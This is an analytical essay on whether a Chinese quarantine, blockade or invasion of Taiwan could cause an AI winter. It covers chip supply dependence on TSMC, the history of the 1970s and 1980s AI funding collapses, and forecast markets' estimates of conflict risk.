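# Could a War over Taiwan Cause an AI Winter?

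## What an AI winter is and why a war over Taiwan could cause one

An AI winter is a long period in which funding for artificial intelligence dries up and much of the work on it stops. By the usual count, there have been two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. AI now depends on a kind of chip that one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost alone. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and may one day try to take by force, so some forecasters have asked whether a war there could cause a third winter. A chip shortage would slow AI down, but it would not necessarily lead to a winter, which is a withdrawal of funding and can also happen without a shortage.

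### Winter, slowdown and lesser setbacks

The term goes back to the boom of the early 1980s. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a debate at a 1984 conference about whether that boom would end badly. In Drew McDermott's worst case, every startup fails, the large companies lose interest, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US military's research agency, added milder possibilities, among them a shakeout and a retrenchment that would set the field back four or five years. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes a winter much like McDermott's, in which research funding dries up, industry investment ends, pilot projects close, and researchers stop using the term AI in their proposals. It distinguishes this from a slow deflation, in which a boom settles at a level the technology can justify.

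None of these descriptions contains a number. Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, supplied one in 2023 while answering a forecast of a new winter: annual global AI investment has to fall by at least 50 percent. On this test a loss of interest or excitement is not enough, because the funding has to go too. (Grunewald gave such a fall a 5 percent chance by 2030.)

Recent investment figures show that the test is useful but not sufficient by itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the money that goes into AI companies through mergers, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings. By that count, investment fell 44 percent, from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, but no winter followed. ChatGPT came out during that period, and the world's stock of AI chips kept growing. The 50 percent threshold rightly excludes that episode, but only narrowly.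 Investment then more than doubled in a single year, to $582 billion in 2025, so a return to the 2024 level would be a fall of 57 percent, even though few people would describe 2024 as a winter. An AI winter is therefore a field-wide fall in AI funding and activity that lasts more than a year, with a halving of annual global investment as its measurable sign.

A slowdown concerns what AI systems can do. Capabilities still improve, but clearly more slowly than before, whatever happens to the funding.

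Several lesser setbacks can be mistaken for an AI winter. Investment can level off. Driverless cars fell short of nearly everyone's expectations, yet Grunewald found little sign that investors had pulled out, and they put more than $12 billion into the companies in 2021. Share prices can also fall while investment rises. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would spend up to $205 billion that year, more than it had planned, and its shares lost 7 percent the next day, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Individual firms can also fail for reasons unrelated to a decline in the field. For example, a startup that builds a product on another company's model may fail because the next model can do the same job without the startup's product.

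War could produce a harder case, in which budgets stay high but there are no chips to buy. The large cloud companies own much of the hardware on which AI runs, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the analysts TrendForce that nine of them will make $957 billion of capital investments in 2026, though some of that has little to do with AI. Stanford HAI reports this kind of spending separately from its investment total. Grunewald's test could apply to either figure, and in a chip shortage the results might be opposite. For example, a company might set aside $100 billion for a year, including $60 billion for chips and servers that never arrive. If it spends only the other $40 billion, on buildings and power supply, its capital spending is 60 percent below plan, which looks like a winter. But investors may still be funding AI companies as eagerly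 as before, so the number of deals may barely change.

If companies still have money for chips but can't find any to buy, the result is best treated as a slowdown rather than a winter. Rents for chips already installed help distinguish the two. In a slowdown of this kind, rents rise because companies that can't buy new chips bid for the use of existing ones. Rents fall in a winter because demand has gone. If the shortage lasts for years, though, companies will return the unspent money to shareholders or invest it in other businesses, and the slowdown will have become a winter.

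### How AI chips are made, and what China could do

Most of the companies that sell AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design their chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. OpenAI did the same with its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom and turned to TSMC to manufacture, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. A foundry's factory is called a fab. It builds circuits layer by layer, at a scale of nanometres, on thin silicon discs called wafers, each of which ends up holding many copies of the chip. Chips made with the newest and finest processes are called leading-edge chips, and they include the main AI processors.

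A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory right beside it, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one working AI chip. TSMC does much of this in-house, and specialist firms such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor also package and test chips. Other companies, many of them also Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers. Stanford HAI calls TSMC a single point of dependency because its fabs make virtually every leading AI chip. Taiwan's role extends beyond TSMC, though, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. A stoppage at the fab or the packaging line is enough to hold up the finished product, even if every other supplier is working normally.

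China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. The losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated to the island in 1949, and it has governed itself ever since. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan but regards it as Chinese territory. The Council on Foreign Relations traces Beijing's present aims to the project of a "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" and to the personal legacy of Xi Jinping, China's president, and says they do not depend on economic gain. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop Chinese companies from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC, which would make little sense if the government wanted Taiwan for its fabs. The timing of a conflict could therefore have nothing to do with the state of AI.

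A conflict over Taiwan could take several forms, with different consequences for chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes measures led by police forces from those led by the military.

CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* describes a quarantine as an operation led by China's coast guard and other law enforcement agencies. In the version Taiwan News summarises, Beijing might announce stricter customs rules and then board non-compliant ships bound for ports such as Kaohsiung. The purpose is to show that China sets the terms for traffic in and out of Taiwan. Most of that traffic could continue, and chip shipments might well continue too, so long as exporters accepted Beijing's paperwork.

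A blockade uses force, or the threat of it, to stop commercial traffic to and from Taiwan. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* treats it as a joint operation of the Chinese armed forces, supported by the coast guard and maritime militia. The fabs might be undamaged but unable to bring in materials or ship out products. An invasion lands troops to take the island, which endangers the fabs and the people who run them.

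China could move from one of these options to another. If Taiwan defied a quarantine, China could escalate to a blockade, which could prepare the way for a landing. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* (2025), which reports on war games at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds subversion as an option and suggests that Xi probably prefers to wear Taiwan down gradually. Such subversion might never interrupt the chip trade.

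### The argument in five premises

The case that a war over Taiwan would cause an AI winter rests on five premises.

1. A serious conflict over Taiwan is likely enough to matter, and it could come before AI has matured.
2. The conflict would stop most of the supply of new AI chips.
3. Replacing Taiwan's production elsewhere would take years.
4. Without new chips, AI progress would slow sharply.
5. Money would leave AI, instead of waiting for the chips to return or growing in response to the crisis.

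The premise about likelihood is also about timing, because a war can't hold back transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at or below human cost, once it exists. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that most AI forecasts assume a conflict over Taiwan would largely be about AI, so war becomes likely only when AI is already powerful enough to be worth fighting over. If China instead acts for longstanding reasons of its own, the war may come years earlier, while AI is still some way from maturity.

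Either of the two premises about supply could be false on its own. A quarantine that let chip shipments through would be a serious crisis, but premise 2 would still be false. If a blockade stopped every shipment but ended within months, or if fabs in other countries replaced the lost production faster than expected, the conflict would interrupt deliveries without causing a lasting shortage.

Premise 4 depends on the difference between the chips added each year and the chips already in use. A war in Taiwan would cut off additions to the stock of compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI systems. Stanford HAI estimates that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Machines already in American and European data centres could keep running. Developers would lose much of their ability to improve AI by scaling, which means using more compute, data and money, but they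 would still have algorithmic progress, which means better methods that deliver the same capability with less compute. The premise holds only if better methods cannot make up for most of the missing hardware.

If the first four premises are true, war breaks out, shipments stop, no other country can fill the gap for years, and AI systems improve at a fraction of their former pace. That would be a severe slowdown, but investment might not fall. Governments might pay almost any price for new fabs, and companies might outbid one another for the remaining chips, so spending on AI could hold steady or even rise while progress stalled. The essay on Taiwan war timelines concludes only that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute. The argument needs premise 5 to get from a slowdown to a winter.

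The usual explanation of earlier AI winters doesn't guarantee that premise 5 would hold. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, repeats the AI researcher Daniel Crevier's account, in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the mass media and then to funders. Funders then withdraw their money because they have stopped believing in the technology. A war would take away the hardware but could leave that belief intact, so funders would need another reason to withdraw. For example, data-centre projects might stop earning while their debts fall due, or war and recession might make other uses of capital more urgent.

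The argument requires all five premises to be true, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability would be about 41 percent that premises 1 to 4 all hold and about 33 percent that all five do. If the fifth premise had only a 20 percent chance, the probability of a slowdown would still be about 41 percent, but the probability of a winter by this path would fall to about 8 percent.

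An AI winter could also start in the financial markets, without any loss of chips. The trigger could be a war scare, such as a large Chinese mobilisation or a quarantine that Beijing announces but enforces only lightly. In that case, TSMC keeps producing and its customers keep receiving their orders, but investors now have to consider that deliveries might stop, and they mark down every company whose plans depend on them. Lenders ask for higher interest or decline to lend. Companies that were counting on outside money cancel projects, and AI investment falls even though the hardware is still for sale.

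How far this could go depends on how much of the build-out is funded by investors and lenders. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will make $1.8 trillion in capital investments through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their businesses will generate over that period. They would have to cover the difference from savings or raise it from investors and lenders, who can change their minds within days.

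The financial route does not need premises 2, 3 and 4, and it needs only a weaker form of premise 1, since a frightening crisis is enough. Any slowdown in AI would then be a result of the winter, as cancelled data centres left developers with less compute than they had planned for. The scare would have to last, because if it passed and lenders returned within a few months, the episode would be a market crash rather than an AI winter.

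## What caused the earlier AI winters

The two earlier AI winters are the best available evidence on premise 5 because they show what has made funders leave AI before. Neither began because computers had become hard to get. The usual explanation is that funders stopped believing in the technology. That is broadly right for the winter of 1987 but only partly explains the winter of 1974, and one historian doubts that there was a winter then at all.

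### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first large funding cut came years before 1974 and affected a single branch of the field, machine translation. From the mid-1950s, American agencies paid for computer programs to translate Russian scientific papers into English. In 1964 the three sponsors, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, had an expert committee, ALPAC, set up to advise them on this work. ALPAC accepted that an agency might fund such research either because it was intellectually challenging or because it would soon save money or meet a need. Most of the money for machine translation had been given for the practical reason, so the committee judged the research mainly on practical grounds.

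Machine translation did badly on those grounds. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes a test in which people read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation. They read 21 percent more slowly than people who had human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editors could correct the output, but when Georgetown University tried this in 1962, it took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Human translators were not scarce either. The federal employment office in Washington had about 500 registered translators looking for work, and no requests for a full-time one.

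The committee put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that American research on machine translation probably received closer to $12–13 million, because the committee's total also included computer equipment, conferences and a research group in Britain. By his account, the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, though Georgetown had already received nothing since 1963, and groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued until 1972 and 1975.

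The committee had not wanted to end computer research on language. After officials grew worried that the report might end computational linguistics too, the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field.

### Vietnam, Congress and DARPA

Most of the money for the rest of AI came from one military agency, ARPA (later DARPA). It reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than everyone else in the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. It funded people it knew, without formal competition and without asking for specific results.

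The Vietnam War made this arrangement hard to defend. Many Americans thought the military had too much power over university science, and in November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work with a "direct and apparent" use in specific military functions. DARPA's managers now had to justify AI research by what it could do for the armed forces.

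The effect on AI budgets was smaller than is usually claimed. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, reports that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", but that demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Some of that pressure came from inside the agency. Lawrence Roberts, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, which officials and Congress could examine.

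DARPA's speech programme shows how the new conditions worked. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and his advisers set a target vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled in advance how to run the tests, and researchers and officials disagreed about the outcome. DARPA dropped the planned second five-year phase. J.C.R. Licklider, who founded the computing office, later said that the project had met its main objectives but not produced a conspicuously good demonstration.

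### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the decisive document was a survey by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI. The Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey with replies from specialists.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw some respectable work in advanced automation, which aims to replace people in particular tasks, and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. He most harshly criticized the third part, mostly robot building, which was supposed to join the other two into a single science. He concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

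Lighthill gave one general reason, the combinatorial explosion. As the number of objects grows, a program that searches through their possible arrangements soon has too many to check. Ten objects can be lined up in about 3.6 million different orders, and twenty in more than two billion billion. A method that works on a table with a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in a warehouse, and a faster computer helps only a little. Lighthill thought programs succeeded only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. He also cited the unfavourable American review of machine translation to support his own criticism.

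The council, which had commissioned the report, had its own reasons to welcome Lighthill's findings. Researchers at Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres, were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the council was concerned about costs. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report in advance, though Lighthill's findings may still have been sincere.

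British confidence in AI then collapsed for almost a decade, according to the introduction to Lighthill and colleagues. Some research continued, but no one attempted another major programme until a review meeting in September 1982. The council was the main funder of science in British universities, as the American AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, so researchers who lost its support had few other sources of funding.

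Accounts differ on whether the report did much damage in the United States. The Defense Department set up a panel to examine DARPA's AI work, and money moved out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. But the National Research Council also records the view of Saul Amarel, a leading American researcher, that "it didn't affect this country".

### Was there a first winter?

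Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, thinks the AI winter of the 1970s is largely a myth. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the story rests on memories from a few elite laboratories and has spread more through online summaries than through scholarly history.

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was growing faster than the rest of computer science. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. Its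 growth had stalled only in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

These figures count people and words, but an AI winter is a drop in funding. Joining a society costs little, and some of the new members were probably students. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 a decade later. If DARPA did supply more than half the world's AI funding, a deep cut there could have halved the total while membership kept rising. Haigh concedes that people at the most visible laboratories may have suffered.

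No such cut appears in the American record, which is a problem for the conventional account. The clear losses were in machine translation, robotics and speech research, and in Britain. They were serious for the people concerned, but they happened at different times and for different reasons, and they don't add up to a field-wide collapse. If an AI winter means that total funding fell by half, the first one is unproven and probably did not happen.

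### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

The winter of 1987 fits the term much better. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote down their rules, ran them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. The best-known expert system, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into detailed plans for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

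Some start-ups sold tools for building such systems, and others sold computers to run them. AI researchers wrote most of their programs in a language called Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines, so several companies built Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed for the language. These companies had built perhaps 7,000 by 1988.

Governments joined in because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to develop a new kind of computer, partly by making machines that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had built some of the first expert systems and co-founded three companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for massive public spending on expert systems. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which brought AI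 back into favour there, and European governments responded with a joint programme called ESPRIT.

The American response included the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA announced in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the armed forces three applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60 percent of the money was for industry. Federal spending on AI research rose quickly, according to figures in the National Research Council's history.

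| Year | Federal AI research, $ million | Without Strategic Computing, $ million | DARPA's basic AI research, $ million | Defense Department's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 57 | 22 | 84% |
| 1985 | 157 | 94 | 34 | 84% |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 | 41 | 86% |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 | 44 | 86% |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 | 36 | 84% |

### The bust

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. Companies such as Sun Microsystems were selling cheaper general-purpose workstations that improved quickly, and by about 1987 some of these could run Lisp as well as the specialised machines. Buyers had little reason to pay extra, and most of the companies that depended on Lisp machines had failed by the early 1990s.

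Expert systems disappointed their owners more gradually. Their rules covered narrow subjects, and a small change in practice could make a system useless, so people had to keep revising the rules. Companies that had bought the software to replace experts had to hire more experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially as the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists.

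Strategic Computing ran into trouble at about the same time, as contractors missed prominent milestones and the Reagan administration cut budgets. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle, though its work on speech recognition was going well. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose account Haigh follows, the agency's leaders then let the programme fade and moved their computer research towards high-performance numerical computing.

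The federal figures do not show a sudden collapse. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell 18 percent in 1988, but total federal spending still rose that year. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included some basic AI research, fell 37 percent, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The commercial decline is easier to see. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline from July 1990 about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry.

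Haigh accepts this as the real AI winter and thinks it lasted about two decades, well past the usual end date of 1993. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. The winter may not have been worldwide, because AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Would the winters have come anyway?

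These histories offer four candidate causes: unmet promises, dependence on a few funders, cheaper rival hardware, and politics. They did not matter equally.

The winter of 1987 would probably not have happened if expert systems had worked as advertised. Relational databases, which store business records in linked tables, also began as a bold academic idea, and start-ups with close ties to universities brought them to market in the same years. Those start-ups thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. A general loss of faith in ambitious software would have hurt them too. The difference was that customers could use databases, unlike expert systems, without constant help from specialists.

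In the 1970s, the gap between results and forecasts mattered more than poor results. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. Even good work looked like failure compared with that forecast. Lighthill praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds, but still thought the field had let its supporters down. However, HARPY's case suggests that a project could meet its targets and still lose its funding, and the British research council was looking for savings before Lighthill began.

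Dependence on a few funders made the cuts deeper, but it did not start them. Work survived where other money was available. IBM kept investing in speech recognition after DARPA stopped, and the German company Siemens paid to revive machine translation at the University of Texas in 1978. With more such sponsors, British AI might have come through the Lighthill report with much less damage. But the many private customers of the 1980s boom did not prevent the bust, because they had all bought much the same product and found the same faults in it. Having many funders therefore protects a field better against one official's change of mind than against a disappointment they all share.

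Cheaper hardware put the makers of Lisp machines out of business, but it is very unlikely to have caused the wider AI winter. It played no part in the downturn of the 1970s. In the 1980s it made AI less expensive by letting expert systems run on ordinary workstations, yet doubts about those systems grew. Without Sun's workstations, the Lisp machine companies might have lasted a few years longer, but their customers would still have faced the cost of maintaining their expert systems' rules.

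Politics is the hardest of the four to judge. Congress would presumably have passed the Mansfield Amendment however well AI research was going, and on its own the amendment seems to have changed the terms of DARPA's funding more than the amount. But it made failure more damaging, because a laboratory that had to show military uses could no longer ask for more time. In the 1980s, political enthusiasm first inflated the boom, and budget cuts then hastened the end of projects that were already in difficulty.

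### Rivalry opened budgets and a war closed them

International conflict can therefore either raise or lower AI funding. Early AI research relied on Cold War funding. During the 1950s, military agencies accounted for about 80 percent of federal spending on research and development, and interest in machine translation came largely from the wish to read Soviet science. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led to the creation of ARPA.

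Fear of a rival could save a project that its sponsor wanted to cut. In 1951 the US Navy's research office planned to reduce its spending on Whirlwind, an early computer at MIT, from $1.15 million a year to $250,000, the National Research Council reports. The project survived, and its technology went into SAGE, a system for defending the United States against enemy bombers. Three decades later, fear of commercial competition from Japan had a similar effect on AI budgets in America and Europe. The British government, which had largely given up on AI after 1973, was funding it again ten years later.

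The Vietnam War had the opposite effect, mainly by turning opinion against military control of university research. There is little sign that the fighting used up money for AI. A different war might not provoke that reaction, and even if it did, a rule like the Mansfield Amendment would do less harm to a technology with obvious military uses.

The ALPAC committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need for machine translation, but it found none. In wartime, officials may find many such needs and may tolerate costs and errors that they would reject in peacetime. But none of these episodes resembles a war that cuts off most of the world's supply of new AI hardware.

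### What carries over to a war over Taiwan

A shortage of hardware has never started an AI winter. In 1987 computers were becoming cheaper and easier to buy. In the early 1970s, researchers at Edinburgh lacked the American machine they wanted because the council was reluctant to pay for it, although the manufacturer would have sold them one. These precedents therefore cannot show whether losing Taiwan's chips would drive investors away.

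The field also has different funders now. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to policy changes at government agencies: a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced little that anyone could sell. The third reason no longer applies, because AI companies have paying customers. Most of the money now comes from private firms, some of which borrow heavily to invest. A policy change at one agency could not have the effect that the Science Research Council's did in 1973.

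Haigh's other two reasons apply again, on a far larger scale. A few companies do most of the leading work, and they depend on computers that cost billions of dollars. Commercial money may be no steadier than public money. Senator observes that commercial hopes drive AI booms, and that the busts that follow also damage research funding. A winter that began in the financial markets could therefore spread to universities and public agencies.

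A chip shortage might also produce the disappointment that ended the earlier boom. Suppose a company has borrowed based on a forecast that its models will improve quickly and its sales will triple. If the chips do not arrive, it misses the forecast, and its lenders lose money even though the technology works as well as before. The lenders may then leave, as customers did in the 1980s, because they did not get what they had paid for.

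The reason investors leave could affect how long they stay away. British AI waited almost a decade for its next major programme, and American machine translation waited about twenty years for substantial funding, because sponsors still doubted that the research would ever be worth the money. Investors who left because of a blockade of Taiwan could return once chip supplies recovered, provided they still had money to invest.

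## How likely a conflict over Taiwan is

Public forecasts put the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at roughly 2 to 10 percent a year. If the annual risk stayed constant within that range, the chance of an invasion from 2027 through 2030 would be between 8 and 34 percent. Even the lower figure is high enough to matter, so the first half of premise 1 holds. Forecasts of a blockade vary much more.

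### The current forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines the estimates of volunteer forecasters. Its main question on the subject is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). In mid-November 2025, 886 forecasters put the chance of an invasion before the start of 2028 at 10 percent, down from 15 percent in September.

Metaculus has a separate question on a full-scale blockade. In November 2025, the 90 forecasters on that question put the chance of a blockade at 40 percent before 2030 and 70 percent before 2035.

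Polymarket users bet real money by buying shares that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents corresponds to a 13 percent chance. TradingPedia reported a price of 15.5 cents in mid-June 2026 for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027. The price had fallen to 13 cents by 29 July, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the market.

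Manifold works similarly, but with play money. In May 2026, its market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32 percent. A comment there quotes a 2025 estimate by Sentinel, a forecasting group, of 43 percent by 2030, with a range from 20 to 70 percent.

The lowest estimate comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2025). Its forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of any of these events between 25 November 2025 and 25 May 2026, and none occurred.

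In the summer of 2026, Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, a commercial analysis, raised the probability of a full quarantine from 10–15 percent to 20 percent for 2027 and 2028 together, after Chinese coastguard ships began asking merchant vessels by radio which Taiwanese port they were bound for. It left blockade and invasion at 5–10 percent. It puts the probability that China will go somewhat further than radio calls, for example by inspecting some ships, above 50 percent.

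### From a deadline to a yearly risk

These figures are hard to compare because their deadlines range from six months to nine years away. Converting each to a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, puts them on the same scale.

If an event that has not yet happened has the same chance h of happening each year, the chance that it does not happen within T years is (1 − h)^T. A probability P of the event within T years therefore implies h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). In June 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 15.5 percent chance of an invasion within about 18 months, or roughly 10 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2030 would be nearly 40 percent. Using the July price, it would be about 35 percent.

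| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Period ends | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Nov 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack, main island | May 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Full-scale invasion | End of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Full-scale blockade | End of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion | End of 2029 | 32% | 10% |
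| TradingPedia, on Polymarket | June 2026 | Invasion, including inhabited outlying islands | End of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Orrery, on Polymarket | July 2026 | Invasion, including inhabited outlying islands | End of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Continuum Economics | Summer 2026 | Blockade and invasion | End of 2028 (from 2027) | 5–10% | 3–5% |
| Continuum Economics | Summer 2026 | Full quarantine | End of 2028 (from 2027) | 20% | 11% |

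Some of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts are converted to risk per year. Manifold's 32 percent is twice Polymarket's June figure, but Manifold's deadline is two years later, so both imply about the same yearly risk. Metaculus and Manifold still differ by a factor of two on the same event, and the yearly risk of a blockade on Metaculus is six times the RAND figure, even though RAND's also covers invasion and other attacks.

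### Why the numbers still differ

Part of the explanation is that the markets define an invasion differently. Polymarket pays Yes bettors if China launches an offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs, including Kinmen, a group of small islands just off the Chinese city of Xiamen. Manifold follows a stricter Metaculus definition, under which China must deploy at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. If China seized Kinmen and stopped there, Polymarket's Yes bettors would win even though every fab was still running. They would probably lose if China blockaded the main island for a year without landing troops, even if no chips were getting out. So neither kind of market quite measures the chance of a conflict serious enough to threaten the chip supply, which is what matters for premise 1.

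Polymarket's price is probably also too high, because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a small return. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an invasion is 7 percent when the market price is 13 cents. A "No" share costs 87 cents and is worth 93 cents by the trader's estimate, an expected gain of about 7 percent. But the trader has to wait 17 months, so the expected return is less than 5 percent a year, with a risk of losing the whole stake. If the stake earns no interest, a government bond may be the better investment, and the trader has little reason to push the price down to 7 cents.

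The market is also thin, and Orrery counted only $16,400 of trading in the contract over 24 hours. Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a new account spent about $37,000 on a similar contract for an invasion by the end of that year, and that another trader held Yes shares worth about $108,300. That contract stood at 13 percent. In such a thin market, a few confident or reckless traders can keep the price up for a long time.

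Metaculus forecasters do not stake money, which removes the problem of tied-up capital, but some of its panels are small. Only 59 people had answered a question about whether China will control at least half of Taiwan before 2030, and they put the chance at 13 percent. The yearly risk implied by the much larger invasion panel would put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 19 percent. For both numbers to be right, an invasion would need about a two-in-three chance of success, unless Taiwan gave in without a fight. That is hard to reconcile with the US intelligence view that an invasion would carry a high risk of failure.

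The 40 percent figure for a blockade is also weak evidence that a blockade is much more likely than an invasion, because it comes from only 90 forecasters. The US Defense Department judges that China can already mount a blockade, and Wuthnow (2026) asks in *China's Use of Force on Taiwan* why it has not done so. One possible reason, according to Continuum Economics, is that a blockade would give up surprise before an invasion and allow the United States to move aircraft carriers closer. A quarantine may well be more likely than either a blockade or an invasion.

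Given these problems, an estimate of about 5 percent a year for an invasion of the main island seems more reasonable than 10 percent. The possibility of a blockade without an invasion makes the total risk of conflict higher, but nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

### What US intelligence says, and what the purges changed

Much of the alarm about a war has centred on 2027, the centenary of China's armed forces. American officials have said for years that Xi ordered the military to be able to take Taiwan by then. This readiness target doesn't commit him to invading. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that the "2027" story has caused needless panic and that many observers overstate the likelihood of war.

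In its March annual threat assessment, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. It also judged that they would prefer to achieve unification without force and recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult. But China insists that unification is necessary for its "national rejuvenation" by 2049, and its forces continue to prepare. Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, finds little surprising in these judgments. The lack of a plan for 2027 is good evidence that China will not invade that year, but little evidence about whether it will invade in, say, 2029.

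The purges of Chinese generals are a newer development. In January 2026 the Communist Party accused the highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, of serious violations of discipline. Investigations and expulsions have reduced the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. The analyst Amanda Hsiao, quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, thinks the purges have in effect set aside an invasion for at least two years. In an analysis published by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026), Urmas Hõbepappel also rules out an attack in 2027 and 2028, and perhaps for a year after that.

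However, purges could raise the risk later. Hõbepappel expects Zhang's successors to carry out Xi's wishes more eagerly, so they may be less likely to warn him that an invasion could fail. China has also continued its long-term preparations. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger list new landing barges, mock attacks on sites modelled on real ones in Taiwan, and stockpiles that would help China withstand sanctions. They cite about 800 forecasters who put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37 percent. McGuire's own estimate is 25 percent, or about 3 percent a year.

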